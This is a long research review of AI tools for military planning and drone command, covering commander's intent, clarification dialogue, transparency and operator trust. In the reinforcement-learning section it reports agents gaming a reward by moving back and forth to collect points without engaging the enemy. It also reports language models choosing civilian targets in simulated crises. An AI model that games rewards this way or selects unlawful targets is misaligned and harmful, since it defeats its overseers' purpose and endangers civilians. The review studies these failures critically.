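A simulated commander described in 2024 work from China's National Defence University was instead meant to imitate a human commander's experience and limits. The natural test is whether it makes the same choices as the human, including the same mistakes. Even a perfect imitation might surprise its superior as often as Shattuck's company commanders did.

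### A high score and a failed mission

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a planning tool for leaders of small units, under development at the US Army Cyber Institute. These leaders have no large staff and sometimes only a few hours to plan. The tool takes a plan from the mapping software they already use and runs it in a simulator. So far it can move one squad along a planned route and help the leader estimate how long the move will take. It can't yet represent scouts or drones, so it couldn't rehearse the river reconnaissance.

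The tool is also meant to generate courses of action by reinforcement learning. Corbett gave a simulated squad the task of defeating an enemy squad and set a limit of six hours on a single desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. Early attempts took more than eight hours. Five later versions finished in time, but none met the standard for success.

| Version | Average score | Training time (minutes) | Enemy losses per run | Own losses per run |
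|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 229 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 209 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shorter planning horizon | 8.66 | 212 | 0 | 0 |
| No points for individual losses | 2.04 | 211 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The three versions with the highest scores never engaged the enemy successfully, and the only one that did scored about 2. Corbett thinks the agents settled too early on a mediocre approach. The scoring rules may help to explain why. Each step towards the enemy earned 0.002 points and a run could last 5,000 steps, so an agent could earn up to 10 points for approaching, twice the bonus for completing the mission. It lost only 0.0008 points for each step away, so it could gain points by moving back and forth. Drones rewarded for flying towards the bridge could also gain points this way without ever watching it.

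Corbett now proposes that the agent start from the leader's own plan and improve on it, using a method that learns from both the plan and the score. This should keep the agent from exploring a very large map at random. It would also keep the results closer to what the leader intended, though a plan is only partial evidence of that intent. Corbett has not yet tested the method, and a study with human leaders is still to come.

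### Tools that staffs use now

Most of the AI that staffs use today helps them find and summarise information. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon's AI chief said the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). During the war with Iran, technologists sat with staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, and prototyped dozens of apps (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

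Thunderforge uses language models to draft plans and orders, and tests courses of action in automated war games. The Pentagon awarded the work in March 2025 to a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. By October 2026 the system was in use at the American commands for the Pacific and Europe, according to *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026). The article reports independent tests in which planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. Mission analysis is when a staff works out what an order requires, so its quality should depend partly on understanding the commander's intent. But the article doesn't name the testers or explain how they judged quality, and it promotes an eBook from Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the system.

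In June 2026, Tucker reported on a system built from AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little prompting, in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. The speed in the headline is an aim. Tucker also notes continuing concerns about how much power such agents should have and who governs them. If options arrive in seconds, the commander's decision is the slowest step, and there will be pressure to shorten that too.

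European armies also want faster decisions. Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, the head of the German army, praised Ukrainian systems in Reuters' *German army eyes AI tools to expedite wartime decision-making* (Siebold, 2026). He said AI could use four years of war data to work out how the enemy had acted in similar situations and recommend countermeasures. Such data may work well for predicting an opponent, but it contains little about what a German commander wants from the next operation.

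Exercises are a safer place to try such tools. Staffs in training usually examine only a few courses of action because each scenario takes so long to prepare, according to Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*. Language models could let them examine many more. Magnuson (2026), in *NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation*, reports that NATO has begun using AI on a small scale to help organise one major exercise, and that its leaders have asked for more. Exercises could also help staffs notice when a model's answers are inconsistent. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, found that Microsoft's Copilot gave different suggestions when they repeated a conversation on another day.

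### Limits that the order leaves out

A plan can serve the stated purpose and still be unlawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether language models respect legal limits when they choose military actions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for countries in 90 simulated crises across three regions, choosing actions from a fixed list over many turns. Drinkall counted how often the models selected civilian objects as targets, which the law of war forbids, and gave each choice a simulated value for civilian harm.

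All three models broke the rule, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90, so the choice of model affects an army's legal risk. The average harm value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

Newer models have since replaced all three, and Drinkall cautions that the results don't predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The simulations also had no human commander whose intent the models could follow or ignore. The simulations tested the outer legal and ethical limits that, according to Pigeau and McCann, apply to every intent.

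The rise over time matters most for replanning. A lawyer who approves the first plan has not approved the fifth, which the software may produce hours later in a worse situation. The software could apply the legal limits to every new plan, and Airbus's experience suggests removing forbidden options instead of penalising them. That works for anything on a list, such as known hospitals, but not for an unmapped school or for judgements about how much harm a military gain can justify.

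### Whether the tool reshapes the intent

Commanders may also adapt to the software. Anyone who uses a planning tool regularly will learn which phrases produce good plans, and may start to think in those phrases. Small signs of this appear in the research. The second piece of feedback in the COA-GPT experiment included the name of a particular game command for the model to use, which no commander would do with a human staff. The Airbus team cut its agent's vocabulary from 125 words to 22 symbols because unused words slowed training. Corbett began with a mission whose success was "easily measured", which was sensible for an engineer, but ease of measurement is a poor reason for a commander to prefer one mission to another.

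At the river, a commander might notice that "watch the bridge" produces clear scores, while "leave the villagers undisturbed" changes nothing on the screen. After a few months, the commander might stop mentioning the villagers in the order. A tool that handles plans better than purposes would reinforce the neglect of higher purpose that Klein found in American statements. Drinkall separates systems that organise information from those that suggest courses of action, and argues that systems of the second kind reshape the decision. A commander who sees three polished options before settling on a purpose may write the intent to fit the favourite. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely.

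Supporters can reply that mission command has always depended on shared understanding, which takes time that staffs rarely have. If a staff finishes its analysis sooner, subordinates get the order sooner and have longer to think and ask questions. Simulation can also expose a badly written intent before anyone acts on it. A commander who watches simulated drones hover over an empty bridge will see that "until the convoy has crossed" was ambiguous and will rewrite it, which also helps human subordinates.

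The reply is stronger on rehearsal than on speed. The Thunderforge figure shows that planning teams worked faster, but not whether the units below them understood the order any better. An army could test this by giving subordinates two versions of an intent, one from before the commander used the tool and one from after. It could then compare how closely their rankings of possible actions matched the commander's under each version, using the same kind of ranking comparison as Winner and colleagues. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) urges officers to command AI. With planning tools, they could start by writing down the purpose before opening the software.

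## Asking, confirming and reporting back

A commander who has written down a clear purpose still has to get it to the drones intact. A radio can drop a word, translation software can pick the wrong bridge, and a planner can pursue a goal that nobody intended. People have the same problems with one another and fix most of them by talking. Talking with a machine helps in the same way, by exposing errors while the operator can still correct them.

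### Grounding

Psychologists use the term grounding for how two speakers establish that the listener has understood a message. Holder takes the idea from Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, who described two phases. The speaker presents a message, and the listener then gives evidence of having accepted it, after asking questions if something was unclear. The evidence can be a nod, a "yes", a paraphrase, a word-for-word repetition, or a sensible next step. Speakers want only as much evidence as the occasion calls for. An operator who says "carry on" needs only a "Roger", but one who has just set a boundary should want more. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) applies the theory to language models. It labels the remarks in a conversation that build common ground, respond to a possible failure or clear up an ambiguity, so that researchers can measure grounding from a transcript.

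A radio removes many of the cues that people give without trying, such as the puzzled face that would prompt a commander to explain again in person. An operator with a push-to-talk radio can't see the listener or interrupt, and neither side can replay a message unless the system keeps a log. Silence is also hard to interpret. It played several different roles in the study of operating-theatre conversation that Holder cites. Silence from a drone might mean that its software has accepted the order, is still processing it or never received it. Holder also cites a review by Jurafsky and Martin, who found that people often become confused and perform worse when a spoken system gives no clear acknowledgement.

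### Which errors each check catches

Armed forces have based drills such as the readback and the back-brief on some of this evidence. The table shows how each check might work for the order about the bridge and Line Bravo.

| Check | A possible reply | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "Received" | A message that never arrived | Anything wrong with its content |
| Readback | The whole order, word for word | A misheard or missing word, such as "not" | A word with two meanings, such as "crossed" |
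| Paraphrase | "Film the road bridge until the last truck is over it" | The wrong bridge, or the wrong meaning of "crossed" | A misunderstood purpose |
| Back-brief | "To help the convoy cross safely, the drones will take turns behind the ridge and report any change of route" | A plan that doesn't serve the purpose | Events that nobody has thought of |
| Clarification question | "Crossed the bridge, or the river?" | A gap that the software has detected | A gap that it hasn't |

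In one Army experiment, a speech recogniser transcribed "turn right 45 degrees" as "turn right for you to grieve". A readback would expose that mistake immediately. But if the software transcribes every word correctly and then misinterprets the order, its readback will still sound correct.

A paraphrase checks the translation only if the software generates it from the version the drones will execute. Otherwise, a language model could accurately paraphrase the operator's English while the planner worked from a faulty formula. The visual back-brief that Schadd and colleagues showed to Dutch officers avoided this problem by displaying the tool's own interpretation.

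Even a good back-brief covers only what people thought to discuss. The company commanders in Shattuck's study had all given back-briefs before the surprises, yet they often failed to do what their battalion commanders expected. Holder describes a training package for small Army teams that adds pointed questions, such as when a teammate will move the troops. An operator could ask the drones, "What will you do if the trucks don't come?" to find out whether the plan covers a diversion.

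All of this takes time, and every transmission could help an enemy find the drones. Holder expects most of the confirming to happen during planning, when there is time for it. Messages during the action can then be short, such as "reached Waypoint 1".

### The conversations behind JUDI

The Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface (JUDI) is a US Army Research Laboratory prototype for spoken conversation between soldiers and robots. Its developers needed examples of how people talk to robots, which differs from how they talk to one another. Since no robot could yet hold such a conversation, experimenters secretly played the robot, a technique called Wizard of Oz.

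*SCOUT* (Lukin, Bonial and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting public collection of 278 dialogues with 93 participants. Each participant commanded a small robot in an unfamiliar building and had to find and count objects such as doorways, shovels and shoes. Participants could phrase their orders however they liked but couldn't steer the robot themselves. They saw a map that grew as the robot's laser scanner moved, and could request still photographs. One hidden experimenter handled the conversation and passed simplified instructions to a second, who drove the robot with a joystick. *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (2024) points out that a real system would be split the same way, with one module talking to the person and another controlling the robot's motion.

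The researchers automated the conversation over four experiments. In the first, the experimenter typed every reply. In the second, the experimenter clicked buttons for standard replies. The third used the same setup in a simulated building. In the fourth, software handled the conversation while a person still drove.

In one exchange, a question and its answer took about eight seconds of an 81-second task. A participant told the robot to go through the doorway, turn round and take a picture. The experimenter replied that there was more than one doorway and asked, "The one to my left?" The participant said it was, and the robot set off. Because the experimenter suggested a particular doorway, the participant could answer in a few words.

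*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) rates SCOUT's dialogue the most spontaneous of the collections of robot instructions it compares. But SCOUT's orders are mainly about moving and taking pictures, which puts them at the simple end of Holder's scale, so a system trained on them would learn little about purpose.

### How JUDI's classifier turns speech into action

JUDI's main language component is a statistical classifier trained on instructions linked to stored responses. A response can be a simplified command, such as "turn to face west then move forward fifteen feet", or a message to the commander. The classifier uses word statistics to score how relevant each response is to a new instruction and returns the best one. If no response scores high enough, it returns nothing, and the system asks the commander to repeat or rephrase the instruction.

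The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Army researchers create pioneering approach to conversational artificial intelligence* (2021) presents the approach as a way for robots to interpret a soldier's intent. Its example, "turn 45 degrees and send a picture", is a basic command that does not state a purpose. Felix Gervits, an Army researcher who worked on the classifier, argued that it had practical advantages over commercial deep learning because it needed far fewer training examples and developers could analyse why it had chosen a response.

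Lukin and colleagues report accuracy between 61 and 75 percent, depending on the training method. More than half of the incorrect responses would still have advanced the task, because they had the same effect as the correct one or differed only slightly, for example in the distance moved. Such small differences are harmless when a robot is exploring a house, but a drone hovering just short of Line Bravo has less margin for error. People also typed the transcripts used for the test dialogues, so any speech recognition mistakes would add to the errors reported.

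Tur and Traum (2022), in *Comparing Approaches to Language Understanding for Human-Robot Dialogue*, retrained the classifier on 2,058 instructions, about twice as many as before. Its accuracy on 183 unseen instructions rose from 75 to 79 percent. GPT-2, an early language model, reached 68 percent after training on the same examples. The table gives each type of mistake as a share of that system's errors.

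| Type of error | Classifier | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly wrong action | 10% | 37% |
| Invented detail | 0% | 6% |
| No response | 8% | 0% |
| Failure to use the surroundings | 16% | 16% |
| Wrong number | 24% | 7% |
| Wrong direction | 26% | 27% |
| Right meaning, different words | 16% | 7% |

The classifier probably got so many numbers wrong because it can only return responses it has stored. GPT-2 could write any number, but it also made things up. Given "go three feet", it added that the robot should move towards a green arrow.

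Reading the translated command back to the operator would have exposed the wrong numbers and directions, which made up half of the classifier's errors. Without a readback, the operator would rarely have had any warning, because the classifier returned nothing, which prompted the system to ask again, in only about three of its roughly 38 errors. GPT-2 always produced an answer, even when its confidence was low. Today's models would very likely make far fewer of these mistakes, but they too can answer confidently when they should ask for clarification.

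### When language models ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that language models given an unclear request often settle on one interpretation and answer it confidently. Telling the models to ask for clarification didn't solve this, because they either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Li and colleagues therefore trained a model by rewarding it for asking when a request was ambiguous and for questions whose answers made the correct response more likely.

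A test of how often software asks about unclear orders should also include clear ones, because software that always asks would score perfectly on the unclear orders and exhaust its operator. *CLEAT* (2026) tests both. Its trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions, and it correctly decided whether to ask in about 84 percent of all cases, clear and vague. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed considerably in how accurately they decided when to ask.

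The consequences of guessing are clearest in software that acts on its own. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave underspecified instructions to widely used programs that write code and manage computer systems. The programs acted on the wrong target mainly because the instructions left the target unclear, as in the example of the two bridges. Hints about how far the damage from a mistake could spread had only a weak effect. An army would want software that became much more likely to ask as the possible harm grew.

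### A statistical rule for asking

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, proposed KnowNo, a method by which a robot decides when to ask for help based on a chosen success rate. A language model lists several possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. The raw confidences are unreliable, so KnowNo uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to turn them into a set of plausible options.

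The developers collect N practice cases and label the right answer in each. For every case they calculate a score, s = 1 − f, where f is the model's confidence in the right answer, so a high score means low confidence. They then choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off, q, is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 cases and an error rate of 15 percent, this is the 341st score.

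In a new case, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose. The method guarantees that

P(the right option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε.

The proof assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the 400 practice cases, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 341 is 341/401, just over 85 percent. This holds even if the model's confidences are poor, but the set will then contain more options and operators will get more questions.

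For the bridge order, suppose q is 0.85, so the software keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.15. The model gives 0.70 to the road bridge, 0.20 to the railway bridge and less than 0.15 to every other option. Both bridges stay in the set, so the software asks which one the operator means. If the operator had said "the road bridge" and the model had given it 0.95, the drones would have gone ahead without asking.

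Ren and colleagues tried KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences. With a target success rate of 75 percent, the robot's plans succeeded in 76 percent of trials, compared with 41 percent when it never asked for help. But it asked at least once in 92 percent of trials. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85 percent, another robot planned correctly 87 percent of the time and asked for help in 67 percent of cases, compared with 81 percent for a simpler method with the same planning success. The kitchen robot completed only 76 percent of its tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

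### What the guarantee leaves out

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantee is an average over many cases and assumes that new cases resemble the practice ones. If a late diversion affects 5 percent of orders, the software could misread all of them and still meet an 85 percent guarantee by handling about 90 percent of the others correctly. Armies would probably collect their practice cases in exercises, but a real enemy would try to create situations that the exercises had not included.

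Ren and colleagues also assume that the robot's description of its surroundings is correct and that the person helps truthfully. They don't model human error, though a tired operator under fire would sometimes make mistakes. The person also has to be reachable. If the set contains two bridges, the software should ask which to use, but the set doesn't indicate what to do when an enemy has jammed the radio and nobody can answer.

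KnowNo's basic rule also counts all errors equally, so filming the wrong bridge is as bad as flying into a helicopter corridor. The earlier calculation of when to ask at Line Bravo depended on how serious each mistake would be. An army could combine the two approaches by requiring a much lower error rate for decisions about boundaries, though the system would then ask more questions.

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) gave the method a harder test, using 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks with a clear and an ambiguous version in each pair. The clear version might ask for coffee in a ceramic mug, and the ambiguous one for coffee in "a mug" when there are several. A good robot should ask about personal preferences but shouldn't need to ask whether to wash vegetables for a salad.

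KnowNo and two other conformal methods did poorly. The robots usually asked about nearly everything or nearly nothing, and their sets of options overlapped little with the choices that were really open. In most cases, telling the model to label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" was more accurate. When Ivanova and colleagues repeated the test on KnowNo's original, simpler tasks, the results were close to those Ren and colleagues had reported. All the models are now old, but the gap between the two sets of tasks is a reason not to rely on a success rate measured on easy orders.

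### Newer methods

Later researchers have tried to reduce unnecessary questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to account for the conformal step that follows, so that fewer options remain in the set and the robot asks less often. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for requesting help by checking whether complete tasks succeed, since slight uncertainty early in a task can lead to a failure much later.

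*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the kitchen robot's problem of making correct plans that it couldn't carry out. The system generates several possible movements, predicts how each would turn out, and describes the results in words. A model then compares the descriptions with the instruction and narrows down the options, which include "none of the above". If only one movement remains, the robot makes it. If several options remain, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and correct its movements.

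The bridge order can produce both kinds of difficulty. The drones may not know which bridge the operator means, and a few words will clear that up. After the trucks turn towards the ford, the drones may know exactly what the operator wants but be unable to see the ford from any permitted position. They then need permission to cross the line or help from somebody else, so asking the operator to rephrase the order would waste time.

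Yuan and colleagues also have the model list the unstated wishes that could be behind an instruction and estimate how likely each is. If someone asks for a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, the list has to include the possibility that the person may be left-handed, even when every movement the model has generated goes to the right. In the ambiguous trials, the calibrated system that could ask questions had a success rate 15 percent higher than a version that simply followed the model's choice. With 20 trials in each condition, the result is promising but imprecise.

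### What a machine should report

Once the drones are in the air, the operator needs to know whether they are still serving the purpose. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory developed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model to decide what a machine should disclose. It has three levels:

- **Level 1:** what the machine is doing or plans to do
- **Level 2:** why it chose that plan
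- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen, and how likely that is

If the trucks turn away, a first-level report would be "Holding at the bridge." The second level would add "The ford is beyond Line Bravo," and the third would add "If the drones stay here, they will probably see none of the crossing." An operator who received only the first level might think everything was going to plan.

Barnes and colleagues summarise three sets of experiments, on defending a perimeter, supporting infantry and planning convoy routes. When an agent was more transparent, people were better at accepting its good plans and rejecting its bad ones. Their trust stayed the same or rose, even though the extra information revealed where the agent's view of the world was wrong.

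In Mercado and colleagues' (2016) perimeter experiment, an agent recommended a preferred plan and a backup for directing a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. The preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions once outside information, such as the commander's intent, was taken into account. People performed better when the agent disclosed more, and their workload and response time did not increase. The situation at the river is similar, because the drones' plan might be sensible given the information their software has, while the operator knows something else.

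All three sets of experiments used static decisions, in which no trial depended on the one before. But an operator following a convoy through a diversion has to keep up with a stream of reports, each of which may replace an earlier one. The SCOUT dialogues averaged 320 utterances in about 20 minutes, and the researchers noted that participants had trouble remembering what they had already seen and asked for. Drones that reported all three levels every few seconds would make this worse.

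Holder cites a measure called the anticipation ratio, which could help designers find the right amount of communication. It divides the number of times a teammate passes on information by the number of times others request it. Drones that sent 12 reports and received four requests would score 3. A low ratio suggests that the operator has to keep asking, but a machine could raise its score by sending many useless messages. Designers would need to check separately that the operator used what the drones sent.

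A report can also cover only what the software represents. Drones with no information about aircraft could explain their plan at all three levels without mentioning the helicopters, and the operator would have to notice the omission. Barnes and colleagues note that deep learning systems may need an extra layer of software to explain their results. The explanation it gives can be clear but wrong about the cause.

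### Reports over a broken link

The orchestrator challenge has a rule, quoted by Breaking Defense, against "false assumptions of control". An ordinary map display could easily break it, for example by moving a drone's symbol along its planned route after contact with it is lost, or by marking an order as complete as soon as the radio sends it.

A safer display would separate orders sent, orders a drone has acknowledged, and orders the drone reports carrying out. It would show the time of the last contact and what the drone will do without further instructions. It could also replace the symbol with a circle that grows over time. Four minutes after reporting, a drone that flies at 15 metres per second could be anywhere within 3.6 kilometres of its last reported position, far enough to have passed the ford.

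No display can remove all the uncertainty. If the operator sends an order and hears nothing back, the order or the acknowledgement may have been lost. The drone could wait for the operator to confirm the acknowledgement, but that confirmation could get lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and have proved that no fixed number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree. The operator and the drones therefore need a rule, set in advance, for what to do if they lose contact.

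### The bridge order over the radio

Before launch, the operator orders the software to watch the bridge. The software reads the order back word for word, and the operator confirms it. The software then gives its back-brief: "From three o'clock, one camera will cover the road bridge until the last truck has crossed. The purpose is to help the convoy cross safely."

The readback was correct, but the back-brief reveals a mistake. "Until the trucks are over the river," the operator says. "They may use the ford." The software checks its map and replies, "The ford is not visible from this side of Line Bravo. May one drone pass the line if the trucks turn?" The operator answers, "Ask me first. Helicopters are using the valley." The software adds, "If there is no contact, all drones will stay on this side." The operator agrees. The exchange has given the software the reason for the line, which it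 could otherwise only have guessed.

The trucks turn shortly after four o'clock. The link is still working, and the drones report, "Convoy heading for the ford. Holding at the bridge because of Line Bravo. Expect to see none of the crossing. May Drone 3 pass the line?" The operator checks with the helicopter unit, which needs the valley until half past four, and starts to reply, "Drone 3 is cleared to pass Line Bravo after half past four."

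Jamming cuts the message off after "Line Bravo", so the drone receives a complete sentence that gives it permission to cross at once, into the helicopters' path. The software reads it back: "Drone 3 cleared to pass Line Bravo now. Confirm." Nobody answers. Because the software treats a permission as valid only after the operator confirms the readback, it applies the rule for lost contact, and all three drones stay where they are.

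The operator's screen lists the clearance as "sent, not confirmed" and shows the last contact at 4:07. It also shows, below that, the agreed rule that the drones will stay behind the line. The operator can't see the ford and knows not to expect video from it, so he or she uses another channel to tell the convoy leader to send a lookout ahead on foot.

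## How a humanlike manner changes operators' trust

In that exchange, the software found a gap in the order, asked a sensible question about it and used the answer. After a few nights like this, an operator might treat it as a colleague who knows what the convoy needs, even though the software may hold only a goal, two constraints and a rule for lost contact.

### From fluent speech to assumed understanding

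People usually judge what others know and want by how they talk. Someone who discusses a river crossing fluently has probably thought about river crossings, and someone who says "we need to get these trucks over" probably wants them across. A language model can talk the same way, but it loses nothing if the crossing fails, and its fluency is much weaker evidence of knowledge.

*Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) uses a scheme by Xiao and colleagues that sorts humanlike cues into how a system looks, talks, acts and appears to reason. A drone interface with no face or name can still give the last three kinds of cue. For example, the message "They have probably turned because the road is blocked" sounds as if it came from a mind.

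Conversation can also lead people to give a machine a social role that its abilities don't support, which *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) calls social misattribution. An operator who calls the software "Scout" may expect it to notice, as a scout would, that the villagers have woken up, even though nobody told it to look. Presenting a language model as a companion also changes which mental capacities people attribute to it, according to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025).

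### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator can have one without the other. Trust is calibrated when a person's reliance follows the machine's actual reliability. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) uses "trust" more loosely, to mean deciding to use a technology because one believes it will perform as expected. That belief can be wrong, so the stricter meaning is more useful for judging a design.

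Suppose drone software identifies vehicles correctly 95 percent of the time in clear weather but only 60 percent in fog, while an operator watching the video is right 80 percent of the time in both. Suppose also that half the nights are foggy. An operator who always accepts the software's answer is right 77.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than one who ignores it. An operator who accepts it on clear nights and checks the video in fog is right 87.5 percent of the time. A voice that sounds equally confident in both conditions makes it harder for operators to rely on the software only in clear weather.

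Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It can lead an operator to act on a false report that a bridge is clear, or to miss trucks turning because the software raised no alarm. The opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite having good reason to follow it.

In the example above, an operator who was equally comfortable with the software in fog and clear weather would do worse than one with no software. Yet armed forces often talk as if more trust were the goal. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the US Air Force's plans depend on trust, and that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions.

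### Experiments that change the machine's manner

In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments in which people received gradually less reliable advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. People's trust declined less when the adviser was more humanlike, especially under greater uncertainty. The differences between advisers largely disappeared when they also used humanlike ways of repairing trust after an error.

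De Visser and colleagues call this persistence "trust resilience". It helps when a reliable system performs badly for a short time, because an operator who gives up on it too soon loses useful advice. But in these experiments the advice kept getting worse, so continued trust was increasingly misplaced. An operator would face the same problem with a drone whose camera was slowly icing over.

Conversational manner also affects what people say about language models. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 participants hold more than 2,000 conversations with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth and cognitive empathy (seeming to understand the other person's state of mind) predicted how humanlike and useful people found the chatbot and how much they trusted it. Competence predicted trust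 and usefulness but not humanlikeness. The effects were stronger for personal topics, such as relationship advice, than for objective ones, so they may be weaker when an operator asks about bridges.

Other experiments measured what people did or believed afterwards, and found much less effect. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and how far it tailored its replies to the user. Between 38 and 44 percent of participants switched from approval to rejection after talking to it, whatever its manner. People who considered the chatbot competent were more likely to follow it, as were people who knew more about AI.

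In two experiments, *Do not fear your robot overlords* tested whether a robot's appearance affects how far its statements mislead people. Participants watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot that looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between. The robot's appearance made no difference. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a doctoral thesis from Lund University, likewise found that users may base their trust more on an agent's performance than on its humanlike looks or behaviour.

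These results don't rule out the argument in *The mind in the machine* that people trust a machine more when they attribute a mind to it. The paper also argues that studies which change only a robot's looks often fail to check whether this changes how much of a mind people attribute to it. Readers of the witness statement may have attributed about as much of a mind to the mechanical robot as to the humanlike one, since both apparently wrote the same prose. If so, removing an avatar but keeping the fluent text would leave the more important cue in place.

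Conversation itself may be the stronger influence on trust. *Personality over Precision* (2025) cites research in which conversational explanations of an AI's output increased people's engagement and trust, but also their reliance on the AI when it was wrong.

### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Most of the military research compares a machine adviser with a human one, or with no adviser. It therefore shows how soldiers treat advice from AI, but not how much the AI's manner affects their response.

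In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each participant had ten seconds or less to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. An adviser then usually gave an opinion, and the participant could switch answers. The researchers described the adviser as a teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, that was either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

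People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, because it includes people who correctly accepted good advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and analysed responses to good and bad advice separately. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Across all trials in the easier rounds, whether the AI was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and the young civilians 9.0 percent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were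 8.3 and 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The cadets may have resisted bad advice because of their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but they also differed from the civilians in other ways. They took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. They were right in 77 percent of practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, who did barely better than chance. The adjustment for practice scores may not remove all of that advantage.

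The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would be a serious case of algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to count cadets as rejecting advice when they kept a first answer that the AI agreed with, although the paper describes excluding those rounds. Each cadet had five easier rounds with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, which gives about 524 trials before any exclusions, close to the paper's count of 516.

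The cadets switched about as often after advice from an AI (6.5 percent of cases) as after advice from a human (6.1 percent). Testing made more difference. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The same description barely affected the civilians, so the cadets came closer to calibrated trust.

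*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study, used a replica of a real Israeli system that recommends targets. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially when many civilians were at risk. More detailed information closed the gap. In the essay *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports no sign of automation bias but warns against relying on a single study. People may also be more careful when they know researchers are recording their choices.

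In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets filmed encounters in which they had to judge whether a person was a threat. Some films carried labels imitating object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The cadets seemed to ignore the labels, since neither the correct nor the incorrect ones detectably changed their decisions. But the cadets could see the person for themselves, whereas an operator who can't see the ford has to rely on the drones' reports.

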